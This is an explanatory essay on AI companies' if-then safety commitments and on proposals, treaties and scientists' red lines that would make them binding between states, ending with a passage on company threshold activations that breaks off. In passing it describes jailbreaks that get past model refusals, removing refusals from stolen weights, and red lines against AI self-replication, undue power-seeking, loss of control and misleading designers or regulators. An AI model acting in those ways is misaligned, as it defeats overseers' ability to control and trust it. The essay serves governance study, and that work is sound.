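# Turning AI Developers' If-Then Commitments into Agreements Between States

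## If-then commitments and the 2024 Carnegie papers

An if-then commitment is a developer's promise that if an AI model has a specified dangerous capability, the developer will delay its release or further development until specified safeguards are in place. The model may not exist yet when the promise is made. AI companies began to publish such promises in 2023, as voluntary policies that each company wrote, interpreted and could amend itself. A company's promise doesn't bind its competitors or developers in other countries, and researchers have since worked on versions that governments could make to one another. The general framework comes from the early company policies and from two papers that Holden Karnofsky wrote in 2024 as a visiting scholar at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington.

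The trigger of an if-then commitment is the event or finding that activates the duty. In company policies it is usually a capability, such as being able to guide an amateur through making a weapon. Developers look for it with evaluations, which test what a model can do or tends to do. Because a test may catch a capability late, developers often add a safety buffer, meaning they act when the capability seems near. Safeguards are measures that lower the risk. Some stop users from getting dangerous help from a model, and others protect its weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. If the trigger is met before the safeguards are ready, the developer pauses.

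### Origins in company policy

In May 2023, in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues proposed that developers test general-purpose models for dangerous capabilities, such as offensive hacking, and separately for any tendency to use them harmfully. The group included staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They recommended that a developer delay a planned training run, or pause one already under way, if a result was sufficiently worrying. The developer could then choose how to respond, with options such as studying the problem, changing the training method or training a smaller model instead.

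Anthropic (2023) narrowed that choice four months later. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, in force from 19 September 2023, set up "AI safety levels" modelled loosely on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. Each level pairs a range of capabilities with the safeguards they require. Anthropic placed its models at the time at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if access to it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it passed half of a set of tasks testing for early signs that it could copy and sustain itself. Anthropic would then have to secure the weights so that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and even a state could do so only at significant expense. It also could not release the model until experts had tried thoroughly to draw dangerous behaviour out of it, a process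 called red-teaming, and found no risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic's ability to build more capable models outpaced its ability to meet these requirements, it would pause.

Anthropic had not yet defined level 4 and promised only to do so before training a level 3 model, since the higher levels described systems that nobody had built. The company credited the underlying framework to Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a testing group later renamed METR. Karnofsky worked with METR on the same idea in 2023. The policy has changed a good deal since then, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is version 3.1.

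The name came from academics. In the same autumn, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major AI companies to lay out "if-then commitments", specific safety measures they would take if specific "red-line capabilities" appeared in their systems. Karnofsky's acknowledgements credit the term to an earlier paper without giving its title, and this is very probably that paper. Its 24 authors, four of them at Chinese universities, aimed for public regulation and wanted company promises to cover the period until it arrived. They wrote that governments must be prepared to license the development of exceptionally capable systems and to pause it in response to worrying capabilities, and that regulators should write national and international standards that depend on a model's capabilities. The revised version, published in *Science* in May 2024,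 also called for policies that take effect automatically once AI reaches set capability milestones.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* followed on 18 December 2023. It covers four kinds of risk (cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and the model's own autonomy) and grades each as low, medium, high or critical. OpenAI gives a model two grades in each category, one before safeguards and one after. The company may release a model only if its grades after safeguards are medium or below, and may develop it further only if they are high or below. The grades before safeguards determine how tightly the company must guard the model's weights, which makes sense because a thief could strip the safeguards off. OpenAI called its thresholds speculative. It described the four categories as a minimal set of "tripwires" for catastrophe, and Karnofsky later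 made "tripwire" a central term.

### The novice example

The Carnegie Endowment published Karnofsky's first paper, *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, in September 2024. He wrote the paper as a primer, and much of it discusses a single commitment that he invented so that no company's commercial or legal concerns would interfere.

Karnofsky chose the risk that a model could stand in for a human expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people have that expertise, and fewer still both have it and would want to use it. A widely available model with the same knowledge would give any determined user an adviser. Karnofsky treats this as a hypothesis. Experts disagree about how far a novice could get with good advice, and researchers were running experiments on the question at the time. Strong enough controls on key materials might also stop a well-advised novice.

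The trigger is what he calls a tripwire capability, one dangerous enough to require strong and possibly costly safeguards. In this case, it is the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, so well that the person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. In notes to the Carnegie Endowment paper, he gives rough values for some of these terms. The person has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise. A substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 percent. He leaves "catastrophic" open but offers the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as one reference point. The values are illustrations, and changing any of them moves the tripwire. For example, the same model might give a trained biologist more than a 10 percent chance of success and a novice a much smaller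 one.

Once a model has the capability, the developer may deploy it only in ways in which a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice, and may store it only where a terrorist or terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain the weights. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should not deploy the model or even keep it. Karnofsky expects that in practice this means pausing development when warning signs appear, since a company that waits for the capability itself could end up with a model it has promised not to hold.

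Both duties are necessary because either one alone can be circumvented. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, but in 2024 users could still get past the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Testers at the British AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute), a government body that examines advanced models, had shown how easy this was. Even a perfect defence against jailbreaks would not stop someone who had the model's weights, because they could train the refusals away. This is also an argument against publishing the weights of a model past the tripwire, as some companies do with theirs. Karnofsky sees a case for forbidding such releases but leaves the question open, because open release has large benefits and a risk might justify tighter security for private models without justifying the loss of public ones.

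Finding out whether a model has the capability is harder than stating the duties. An experiment would come close to settling the question if it gave determined people without relevant expertise time, money, basic equipment and the model, then compared their success at the task with that of a control group that had everything except the model. Nobody could run it, most obviously because the participants would be producing and releasing real weapons, so Karnofsky describes substitutes that are easier to run but less direct.

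The closest tests are laboratory studies in which participants attempt harmless tasks of similar difficulty, but these are expensive and slow. Researchers can also have a human expert stand in for a future model, advising one group of participants by text message while another group works without an expert. This shows which steps novices find hardest and where advice helps most, and it gives some indication of whether the threat is real, though it doesn't measure any particular model. They can then use the transcripts to build quick automated tests. In 2024, developers mostly used simple question-and-answer tests on chemistry and biology, which are the cheapest option.

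If a model does worse on the cheap tests than a person without advanced AI, it is unlikely to make a good adviser on weapons, but a model that does well may or may not make one. Anthropic followed this logic when it tested its Claude 3 models in 2024. It deliberately set the bar low, so that a model clearing it would prompt expert review. In its trial with human participants, it found what it believed to be a minor gain in accuracy over internet search. Testers will underrate a model if they prompt it badly, or fail to fine-tune it or give it tools, and will overrate it if it has memorised similar problems from its training data.

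The buffer is meant to catch a capability before it is fully present. The Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic's 2023 policy as an example. Anthropic planned to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure of training effort that also credits better algorithms, and aimed for a sixfold buffer. Suppose the dangerous level is at 600 units and the test trips at 100. A model tested at 99 units does not trip it, but the next test comes by 396 units, where the model trips it while still short of 600. If the buffer were smaller than the testing interval, a model could cross the dangerous level between two tests. The calculation assumes that capability rises fairly smoothly with effective compute and that the testers have located the dangerous level correctly. The second assumption is especially hard to check before anyone has built the dangerous model.

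Safeguards need testing as well. For deployment, Karnofsky suggests a red team, perhaps from outside the company, which certifies the protections only if it has tried to break them and failed. Security for model weights is harder to define because a single weakness can defeat the other protections. Google DeepMind and Anthropic both drew on guidelines from RAND, an American research organisation, on the protection needed against different types of attacker. Google DeepMind's first framework, however, listed dangerous capabilities and safeguards without specifying which safeguards each capability required. The company decided that case by case, so an outsider could learn that a model had reached a threshold and still not know which safeguards the company had to apply.

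### Criteria for tripwires, and limit evals

In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (December 2024), Karnofsky asked which capabilities if-then commitments should cover. Companies had published thresholds without explaining how they chose them. He proposed five criteria and then six candidate tripwires, covering weapons, cyber operations, persuasion and AI research itself.

To qualify, a capability needs a plausible threat model, which explains how a widely deployed model with that capability would add to the risks society already faces. Reducing the risk must also require difficult safeguards, because a developer can adopt easy ones without an elaborate promise as soon as the danger looks even somewhat plausible. The potential damage must be very high, and the description of the capability must be able to guide the design of a demanding test. Finally, the capability should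 be one that might emerge relatively soon, which for Karnofsky mostly means abilities comparable to those of some human experts, in a system that works through a computer as a remote employee does.

He looked for threats with a nontrivial likelihood of a catastrophe costing society more than $100 billion, or a substantial likelihood of one costing more than $10 billion. A smaller loss must be more likely to qualify; for example, a 1 percent chance of losing $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of losing $10 billion both have an expected loss of $1 billion. For scale, he cites an estimate of $10 billion for the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 and trillions for Covid-19. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI had both defined catastrophic economic damage as hundreds of billions of dollars, so his lower figure covers purely economic disasters that theirs would exclude.

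The figures rest on a cost-benefit test: safeguards should prevent more expected damage than they cost, including the lost benefits of a delayed or restricted model. Karnofsky also counts damage net of society's defences. AI that was very good at fraud might fail the test because banks that saw early cases would invest in detection before losses grew too large. He does not claim that anyone could do these calculations properly. Most of his candidate tripwires had been through some exploratory analysis, but none had an in-depth public study behind it, and he thought the case for the cyber tripwires was probably weaker than for some of the others. The dollar amounts are useful for drawing up a shortlist, but they are a poor basis for telling two governments that one risk has crossed the threshold and another has not.

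The demand for a testable description addresses a weakness of the cheap tests. Models will do well on all of them as they improve, so a good score will prove little. Karnofsky introduces the limit eval, the hardest evaluation of a capability that could in principle be run within a year or so and used to make a decision. In the novice example, the model would have to guide an amateur all the way through a safe task as difficult as making the weapon. Such a test is expensive, but developers could fall back on it if capabilities advanced rapidly. It also helps designers of cheaper tests choose what to test. They can use any task that a model must be able to do to pass the limit eval, since a model that fails that task should fail the limit eval too.

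A model that passes might still lack the tripwire capability, because success in a controlled setting does not establish that it would raise risks in the world. But by then the developer would have no practical way to find out. Karnofsky writes that the developer should arguably assume a strong possibility that the capability is present and bring in the costly safeguards. This may be the paper's most useful idea for an agreement, because two parties who disagree about how dangerous a model is could still agree beforehand on what happens if it passes a named test.

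### Conceded limits and a financial interest

In the September Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky acknowledges several limits of if-then commitments. He calls work on them "experimenting and prototyping" and warns that they may not be developed enough to contain extremely dangerous capabilities if these arrive within a few years. Probably nobody will ever be able to rule out entirely that a model has a tripwire capability, partly because later techniques can reveal capabilities that its testers missed. People who think the danger is huge and imminent are unlikely to find the framework cautious enough. The framework also doesn't cover some harms, particularly those that build up through many small incidents, where noticing and reacting may work better than committing in advance. The list of risks could also be wrong, although he thinks strong security for model weights would help against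 dangers nobody has yet identified.

In response to the uncertainty, Karnofsky (2024) suggested in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* that early release and iteration may be the best hope of reducing risk at a satisfactory pace. This approach suits a company better than a treaty, because a company can amend its own policy when a test turns out to be badly designed, whereas changing a treaty's terms normally requires the other parties' consent.

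Of the problems Karnofsky concedes, enforcement matters most for governments. He writes that, in the long run, one should not expect voluntary promises to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities. Any given capability also gets cheaper to produce, so more developers will reach it, including some that have promised nothing, and the careful ones may lose ground. For that case, he suggests an escape clause that releases a company from its promise if a rival outside the commitments comes close to building more capable models.

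Karnofsky also has a stake in the companies concerned. According to disclosures in the Carnegie Endowment primer and his December sketch, he is married to the president of Anthropic and has financial exposure, through his spouse, to both Anthropic and OpenAI. Such companies can more easily accept an arrangement that lets development continue until a defined danger appears than an immediate limit, so a reader can fairly discount his preference for company experiments before binding rules. But he also writes that developers should eventually face stricter regulation than they would impose on themselves.

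### How far the papers go towards states

In the September 2024 Carnegie Endowment paper, Karnofsky sketches a path from voluntary policy through industry standards to regulation. For one to two years, companies and perhaps governments and civil society groups publish voluntary commitments, while those that already have them learn which evaluations and safeguards are practical. AI safety institutes may advise on where to set the tripwires. Formal industry standards and outside audits could then become more important. Once practices are mature enough for formal standards, "imaginably" in about two years, policymakers could base regulations on the commitments that had proved workable. The earliest such regulation would therefore have come around autumn 2026. At the time of the paper, Karnofsky thought it was too soon for laws to require particular commitments, but not too soon to give companies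 incentives to write their own.

Karnofsky says little about measures beyond national regulation. In the September paper he writes that the framework will need regulation "and likely even international coordination", and in a note he quotes a pledge by sixteen companies to set thresholds with input from their home governments "as appropriate", in line with international agreements that those governments have joined. He raises international coordination again in the December paper, when he discusses AI that automates AI research. He writes that a lead in that field could reinforce itself, that the race for it could create a danger of violent conflict, and that a framework for regulatory oversight and international coordination could be important for avoiding that. He expressly leaves enforcement, transparency and accountability out of the December paper.

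Neither paper contains a design for a treaty. Karnofsky names no parties, gives no state a right to inspect another, and does not say who would declare a tripwire reached if governments disagreed. States appear in the papers mainly as regulators of their own companies, as advisers through the safety institutes, and as adversaries. Foreign intelligence services might steal model weights, and two of the six tripwires concern help a model could give a "moderately resourced" state programme, one for chemical or biological weapons and the other for cyber operations. In an agreement between governments, some of the states making promises would be the same ones the safeguards are meant to keep out.

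## Proposals to make them commitments between states

A company that makes an if-then commitment makes a promise about its own conduct. It runs the tests, holds the model weights and employs the people who would have to stop work. A government that made the same promise to another government would be responsible for companies it does not run, so it would need a law requiring them to report what they are training and an authority able to order them to stop. It would also be responsible for its own projects. No company's policy covers the models that a defence ministry builds for itself, yet a rival government may worry about those most, and the ministry has strong reasons to keep them secret.

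Evidence is also harder to share. A company that finds a dangerous capability can act on test results that nobody outside has seen. A rival government would have to trust those results, or trust that no such capability had been found. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of proposals made since 2023, reports that a government institute may be able to run the most searching tests only on models developed in its own country, because those tests need access to a model's inner workings and often a security clearance. Each state would then depend on the other's institute to test the other's models.

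Researchers who still want an agreement argue that harm from AI crosses borders and that competing states will neglect safety. They add that the supply chain for AI hardware is global, so even checking compliance requires several countries to cooperate.

### The conditional AI safety treaty

The most direct attempt to give states an if-then commitment is the conditional AI safety treaty, which Otto Barten of the nonprofit Existential Risk Observatory proposed in TIME in November 2024. He took up the call for if-then commitments that Bengio, Hinton and colleagues had published in *Science* that year. Countries that signed, including at least the United States and China, would halt any potentially unsafe training within their borders once AI came too close to escaping human control. Barten left it to the AI safety institutes to decide how close was too close, reasoning that they know how to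 evaluate models and are independent of the companies that build them.

Barten presented the treaty as an alternative to an immediate global pause, which many people consider politically impossible. It would not affect existing models, all of which he considered far below the danger level, and it would never affect systems built for a single task, such as climate modelling. Developers could also keep building more general systems if they showed a regulator that the risk of losing control was below, say, 0.002 percent a year, which he described as the accepted figure for nuclear reactors. A government could therefore sign without giving up anything it had at the time, but it would face its first real sacrifice just when the technology had become most valuable and a rival might be close behind.

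Scholefield, Martin and Barten developed the idea in March 2025. Their treaty would cover any model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, or compute, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). This threshold is a first filter for finding models that may be dangerous. The institutes would set it, revise it and add other measures if compute alone proved too crude. The number of developers covered would depend heavily on the threshold. Among the international proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review, the researchers Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil suggest 10²¹ FLOP and the campaign group PauseAI suggests 10²⁵, ten thousand times as much. The European Union's AI Act uses 10²⁵ to identify models with systemic risk, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set its reporting threshold at 10²⁶.

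Crossing the threshold triggers audits of the model and its developer rather than a halt. AI safety institutes or other public bodies would evaluate the model during its development, at intervals the institutes approve, and with enough access to examine at least part of its inner workings as well as its answers. Accredited private firms could audit security and governance. The security audit would check whether an attacker could steal the weights, source code or training data. The governance audit would cover the developer's procedures for managing risk and its safety culture, a term from the nuclear industry for attitudes and habits that put safety first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) assesses safety culture at nuclear facilities by reading documents and interviewing staff, and Scholefield and colleagues have a similar method in mind. The institutes could also demand a safety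 case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks stay below a stated level.

If the institutes then determine that a model poses an unacceptable risk, signatory states must ensure that its developer pauses work on it. The risk may come from loss of control, another malfunction or malicious use, whereas the version in TIME covered only loss of control. The treaty would "ideally" cover public and private projects, both civilian and military. The qualifier matters because a government that kept its military projects out of the treaty could move a paused model to its defence ministry and continue the work. Several rival plans would let an international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exemption.

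The compute threshold is the easiest part of this design to write into a treaty as a number, but it only determines which models the institutes examine. The institutes' judgement triggers the duty to pause, and Scholefield and colleagues do not specify which capabilities would require a pause or which safeguards would allow work to resume. A developer using Karnofsky's framework can know in advance which capability triggers a commitment and what protection it must then have, whereas a government under the conditional treaty would learn this when the institutes reached their finding.

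A general standard would have some advantages over a list of dangerous capabilities. It would cover capabilities that nobody had foreseen when the treaty was written, and it would not need renegotiating when testing methods changed. But governments would sign without knowing what might stop their own leading projects, and a government that disliked a finding could dispute the judgement without openly breaking the treaty.

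The wording also leaves the burden of proof unclear. Scholefield and colleagues write that institutes should be convinced that a model does not pose an unacceptable risk, which puts the burden on the developer. But their next sentence requires a pause if the institutes determine that the model does pose such a risk, which puts the burden on the institutes. An institute could easily be neither convinced that a model is safe nor able to show that it is dangerous.

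The review describes researchers who disagree about whether officials should have to prove that a model is dangerous or developers should have to prove that it is safe. Luca Righetti assumes that officials will have to show danger, so he wants tests whose results would persuade policymakers and the public to accept a pause. His example is a randomised trial with novices, much like the experiment Karnofsky imagined. Miotti and Wasil think developers should have to supply positive evidence of safety, as companies do in other high-risk industries, although they accept that developers cannot yet fully demonstrate it. The British institute has also stated that evaluations cannot yet certify a system as safe. Few models above the threshold might therefore pass if developers had to prove safety, but institutes might rarely be able to stop a model if they had to prove danger.

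A numerical limit on risk would not solve the problem. Scholefield and colleagues cite the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's goal of keeping the chance of damage to a reactor's core below 1 in 10,000 (0.01 percent) a year, which is five times Barten's figure for reactors. Engineers can estimate this chance from the design and operating record of real plants. There is no comparable record for loss of control over an AI model, so two institutes could calculate very different numbers from the same tests.

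It is also unclear which institutes would decide. Barten's article listed China among the countries with an AI safety institute, but the 2025 paper describes it as having no official national one. Researchers had identified five Chinese bodies that do similar work between them, including the Shanghai AI Lab and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. China, one of the two countries the treaty could not do without, therefore had no obvious body to make the finding when the terms were published. The paper cites joint tests of OpenAI's o1 and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet by the British and American institutes as evidence that the approach can work. Those tests show that public bodies can audit models and share results across a border, but the two governments are allies, and neither was asking the other to halt anything.

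In their abstract, Scholefield and colleagues give an international network of institutes the authority to pause development, but in their detailed provisions each state is ultimately responsible for enforcing a pause. The provisions include no procedure for when one state's institute clears a model and another's rejects it, which seems the most likely dispute between rivals. Scholefield and colleagues do suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce suspicion between states.

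According to the paper, an agreement may require a change in how the public and policymakers see the risk, and people may respond only once AI has done concrete harm. The paper therefore recommends that governments start with incident reporting, audits of security and governance, and rules that make cloud computing companies identify their customers. A government could adopt all of these on its own, and each would give it some of the information and legal powers it would need to keep a later promise to other states.

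### Coordinated pausing and the framework convention

*Coordinated Pausing* (2023), by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposed an earlier scheme that tied a pause to evaluations, but its parties were the developers of the most advanced AI models rather than states. As Scholefield and colleagues describe it, the results of tests for dangerous capabilities determine whether a developer may continue with a model. This trigger is narrower than unacceptable risk because it concerns only what a model can do, so developers would not also have to agree on how likely the resulting harm was.

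A scheme of this kind would address one weakness of separate company policies, under which each developer would have to stop alone. It would not bind a government's own projects or a developer that stayed out. States could still use its trigger. The conditional treaty partly does so, since evaluations are the main evidence its institutes would consider, but it also adds a judgement about acceptability, which an agreement based only on test results would lack.

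*Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* (Cass-Beggs, Clare and colleagues, 2024), written for the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, proposes a treaty that first settles general objectives and institutions and leaves detailed duties to later agreements called protocols. The best-known example of a framework convention is the United Nations climate convention of the 1990s. This approach would let governments agree that dangerous AI calls for joint action before they could agree on which AI is dangerous. But they might sign the general part and never settle the rest, so Cass-Beggs and colleagues want a protocol on AI safety to be an early priority.

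Under that protocol, no state would allow an AI system that poses an unacceptable risk to global public safety to be developed or used within its "sphere of effective control" unless the international community had authorised it. States would also enforce common standards and cooperate with monitoring of AI facilities. The phrase "effective control" would partly resolve the difficulty with states as parties, because it makes a government responsible for what it allows as well as what it does. On an ordinary reading, it would cover both private companies and defence ministries. It might also cover a data centre that a state runs abroad, which Barten's phrase "within their borders" would not.

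The protocol sorts AI systems into four tiers by their risk to the world. Systems with negligible risk need no international rules. Anyone who develops or uses a system with manageable risk needs a licence, which national authorities may issue under common standards. Licence conditions could include outside safety evaluations and protection of the weights against theft. Systems with higher but still tolerable risk may exist only in a joint international laboratory, to prevent companies and countries from racing to build them. Nobody may develop a system with unacceptable risk until adequate means of controlling it become available. This last rule is an if-then commitment that gives a general condition for ending the prohibition but does not specify the safeguards required.

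Cass-Beggs and colleagues illustrate the tiers with two possible futures. If AI advances slowly and researchers learn to control it well, national governments could manage nearly everything, and few models, if any, would have to move to the joint laboratory. If AI advances quickly and no reliable method of control exists, many of the most advanced systems would be too dangerous for any company or government to build, and even the laboratory would not train the most powerful ones. The main diplomatic appeal of a conditional agreement is that governments could sign the same text even if they disagree about which future is coming.

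They also separate the decision about how much risk to tolerate from the assessment of how much risk AI poses, both of which the conditional treaty later gave to the same institutes. A political council of states would set the tolerable level of risk, using other industries as a guide, and a scientific commission would assess the risk from AI. A separate agency would set standards, monitor compliance and enforce the rules, and an adjudicator would hear disputes. Separating the two tasks seems better for rival states. Scientists have no special authority to decide how much danger a country should accept in return for medical advances or economic growth, and a government is more likely to respect a limit it voted for.

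Where scientists disagreed about a system's risk, the most cautious estimate within a reasonable range would guide regulators. Cass-Beggs and colleagues expect this to encourage developers to improve the science of risk assessment. This rule would also give much influence to whoever decided which estimates were reasonable, and a state could use an alarming estimate to hold back a competitor.

The paper does not specify capabilities or tests for the tiers. It describes methods for measuring risk as still at a very early stage, and it leaves open how much assurance to demand before development continues, who would measure that assurance, and whether anyone can obtain it for an unprecedented technology. A core group of states could adopt the protocol first, but the paper calls for it to apply eventually to every country, since a single country outside the protocol could impose the risk on all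 the others.

### Red lines from the scientists' dialogues

Scientists from China and the West have worked on common limits through the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). Andrew Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin of Tsinghua University in Beijing, Yoshua Bengio, and Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, began the series in October 2023. Its first statement (IDAIS, 2023) urged governments and developers to adopt mandatory registration and outside audits of advanced models, with procedures for shutting down unsafe ones immediately.

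The second meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced actual limits. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should do or be able to do:

- copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance;
- act to increase its own power and influence unduly;
- substantially increase anyone's ability to design weapons of mass destruction, or violate the biological or chemical weapons conventions;
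- carry out cyberattacks on its own that cause serious financial losses or equivalent harm;
- consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross one of the other lines.

Some of these lines would work better as triggers than others. Testers can try to find out whether a model can copy itself, but whether it has increased its influence "unduly" is a matter of opinion and can be judged only after the fact. The line on deception is probably the hardest to apply, since a model that crossed it would be giving misleading evidence about all the others. The signatories knew that the lines needed more work and asked for methods to make them measurable before any model came near them. They put the burden on developers to show convincingly that their systems will not cross a line.

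Their plan for enforcement is more specific than the lines. Governments would immediately require developers to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds, which would show each government what companies were building in its territory. National regulators would then adopt rules in line with a global standard, and a country would have to pass an international audit of its rules to access global markets. Because the audit would examine regulations, which are mostly public, a country would not need to open its companies' models to foreigners. However, a country with good rules could pass even if it applied them badly.

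On the second day, the scientists took the red lines to senior Chinese officials. The officials "expressed enthusiasm about the consensus statement", according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* by FAR.AI, an AI safety research group. Their enthusiasm did not commit China to anything, but it suggests that they did not dismiss common limits as a Western device for slowing China down.

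According to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the next meeting, in Venice in September 2024, focused on how to enforce the Beijing red lines. The result, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024), is much closer to the company policies, which its signatories intended to build on and harmonise. It introduced early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to a red line. Models below these thresholds would need only limited testing. Above certain capability thresholds, developers would have to present a high-confidence safety case before deployment, and independent auditors would check it. For models past the early-warning thresholds, states could also require independent experts to approve the case before any further training.

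This puts the safety buffer used in company policies into public law, and it makes a better trigger than the Beijing list. But the signatories set none of the levels. They also left the decision to national authorities, so two countries could place the same model on different sides of a threshold. To limit this, the signatories asked states to work towards recognising one another's safety frameworks.

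In the near term, states would make more modest commitments to one another. An international body would bring together national AI safety authorities, which would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, preparing contingency plans and setting "tripwires". The statement does not define "tripwire", so the word could mean a capability, as it does for Karnofsky, or some other warning sign. The body might later use rewards and penalties, such as market access, to make states enforce the safety framework at home. In the longer term, the signatories wanted an international regime to prevent the development of models that could cause a global catastrophe.

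Later dialogues returned to the same themes. In July 2025 Chinese and foreign scientists signed a "Shanghai Consensus" that called for red lines and for research into systems that are safe by design, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China's *Special Edition* on that month's World AI Conference. A post on the Chinese portal NetEase says the first of its three governance measures would require the most advanced models to pass safety evaluations, including outside assessments, before deployment.

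At the fifth meeting, held in London in 2026, the scientists turned to attacks by people using AI. They warned that groups with little technical skill would gain some of the cyberattack capabilities of states within a year, and that biological misuse would follow soon after. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a call for states to commit to coordinated prevention. The priorities include stronger safeguards on advanced models and better evaluation. The university's account mentions no threshold and no duty to pause. Rival governments may find it easier to agree on stopping criminals and terrorists than on limiting their own models, since each can tighten safeguards at home without worrying that it is giving up a lead.

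### The Global Call for AI Red Lines and a 2026 declaration

Two civil society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025 and manage the campaign. More than 300 prominent people have signed, including 11 former heads of state and ministers and 15 winners of Nobel or Turing prizes. They urge governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026 and to have them operational by then, with robust enforcement mechanisms. The campaign does not endorse any specific red line that could serve as the trigger for an if-then commitment, and it leaves the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats.

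The organisers define red lines as prohibitions on uses or behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to permit under any circumstances. This is stricter than an if-then commitment because no safeguard would lift the prohibition. But several of their examples are conditional. They would prohibit the "uncontrolled" release of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure, and systems able to replicate themselves without explicit human authorisation. They also count company policies, including OpenAI's rule on critical cyber capabilities, as red lines already taking effect. An agreement on red lines might therefore contain many if-then commitments, and negotiators would have to decide for each one whether any safeguard could be good enough.

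The organisers imagine enforcement through a binding treaty that each country turns into national law. National regulators would license advanced systems, require audits and punish violations. An independent international body modelled on the IAEA could check that companies and countries comply, and the organisers think the existing network of AI safety and security institutes could help.

Their timetable is less ambitious than the signatories' call for a working agreement by the end of 2026. By that date, they hope for either a General Assembly resolution that invites negotiations or a joint statement by willing states that launches negotiations for a treaty.

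In the meantime the campaign has held six workshops in five countries and has been in contact with diplomats from more than twenty. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes one session, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which risks nobody should permit and what enforcing a prohibition would take, including whether it was politically feasible. According to the organisers, the same six subjects came up at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, lethal autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and the safety of children. They see potential convergence, and the list would make a reasonable agenda. But a treaty's trigger has to settle whether a particular model is close to loss of control, and people who agree that loss of control is unacceptable can still disagree about that.

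The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (July 2026) has a clause with a clearer condition. It addresses recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI. The signatories hold that no organisation should start this process in fully automated form, and no government should permit it, without the means to monitor the systems and halt them if necessary. The clause has both halves of an if-then commitment and addresses governments directly. But it names nobody to judge whether a process is fully automated or whether the means of halting it would work. A developer could also keep one employee involved and argue that the clause did not apply.

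The table sets out the trigger and the duty in each proposal, in order of date.

| Proposal | Date | Trigger | Who decides | Duty | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alaga and Schuett, coordinated pausing | 2023 | Results of dangerous-capability evaluations | The results determine whether work may continue | Developer pauses | AI developers |
| Cass-Beggs and colleagues, framework convention and protocol | 2024 | Unacceptable risk to global public safety | Political council sets the limits; scientific commission assesses the risk | Allow no development or use within the state's effective control | A core group of states, eventually all |
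| IDAIS, Beijing | March 2024 | Five red lines; registration above compute or capability thresholds | National regulators; an international audit checks their rules | Adopt rules that keep systems from crossing the lines | States, with market access as the incentive |
| IDAIS, Venice | September 2024 | Capability thresholds, including early-warning levels (not set) | National authorities, with independent experts | Require a safety case before deployment, possibly before further training | States, through a body of national safety authorities |
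| Barten, conditional AI safety treaty | November 2024 | AI too close to loss of control | AI safety institutes | Halt potentially unsafe training within the state's borders | At least the United States and China |
| Scholefield and colleagues, conditional AI safety treaty | March 2025 | Finding of unacceptable risk in a model above a compute threshold | AI safety institutes | Ensure that the developer pauses | States including the United States and China |
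| *Global Call for AI Red Lines* | September 2025 | Red lines still to be defined | Governments, perhaps with an international verification body | Agree on enforceable red lines by the end of 2026 | All governments |
| Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Rome Declaration | July 2026 | Fully automated recursive self-improvement | Nobody named | Do not permit it without the means to monitor and halt it | All governments and organisations |

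## What developers did when their own thresholds were reached

No agreement between states has tested these designs, but companies' own commitments began to take effect in 2025. Anthropic first applied its stricter safeguards to a model that May. OpenAI then treated models as having reached its "high" thresholds in biology and cyber operations and, by September 2026, its "critical" threshold in cyber operations. In each case, the company judged the evidence itself and published the main account of what it did next.

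### Declarations on incomplete evidence

By 2025, Anthropic's policy required level 3 safeguards both when a model had reached a capability threshold and when the company had not yet determined that the model was sufficiently far below one. The second condition applied to Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025. Anthropic wrote in *Activating ASL3 protections* (2025) that it did not yet know whether the model needed the stricter standard. The worry was biological weapons, which evaluators thought the model might be able to help novices build, according to a TIME report described in *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum.

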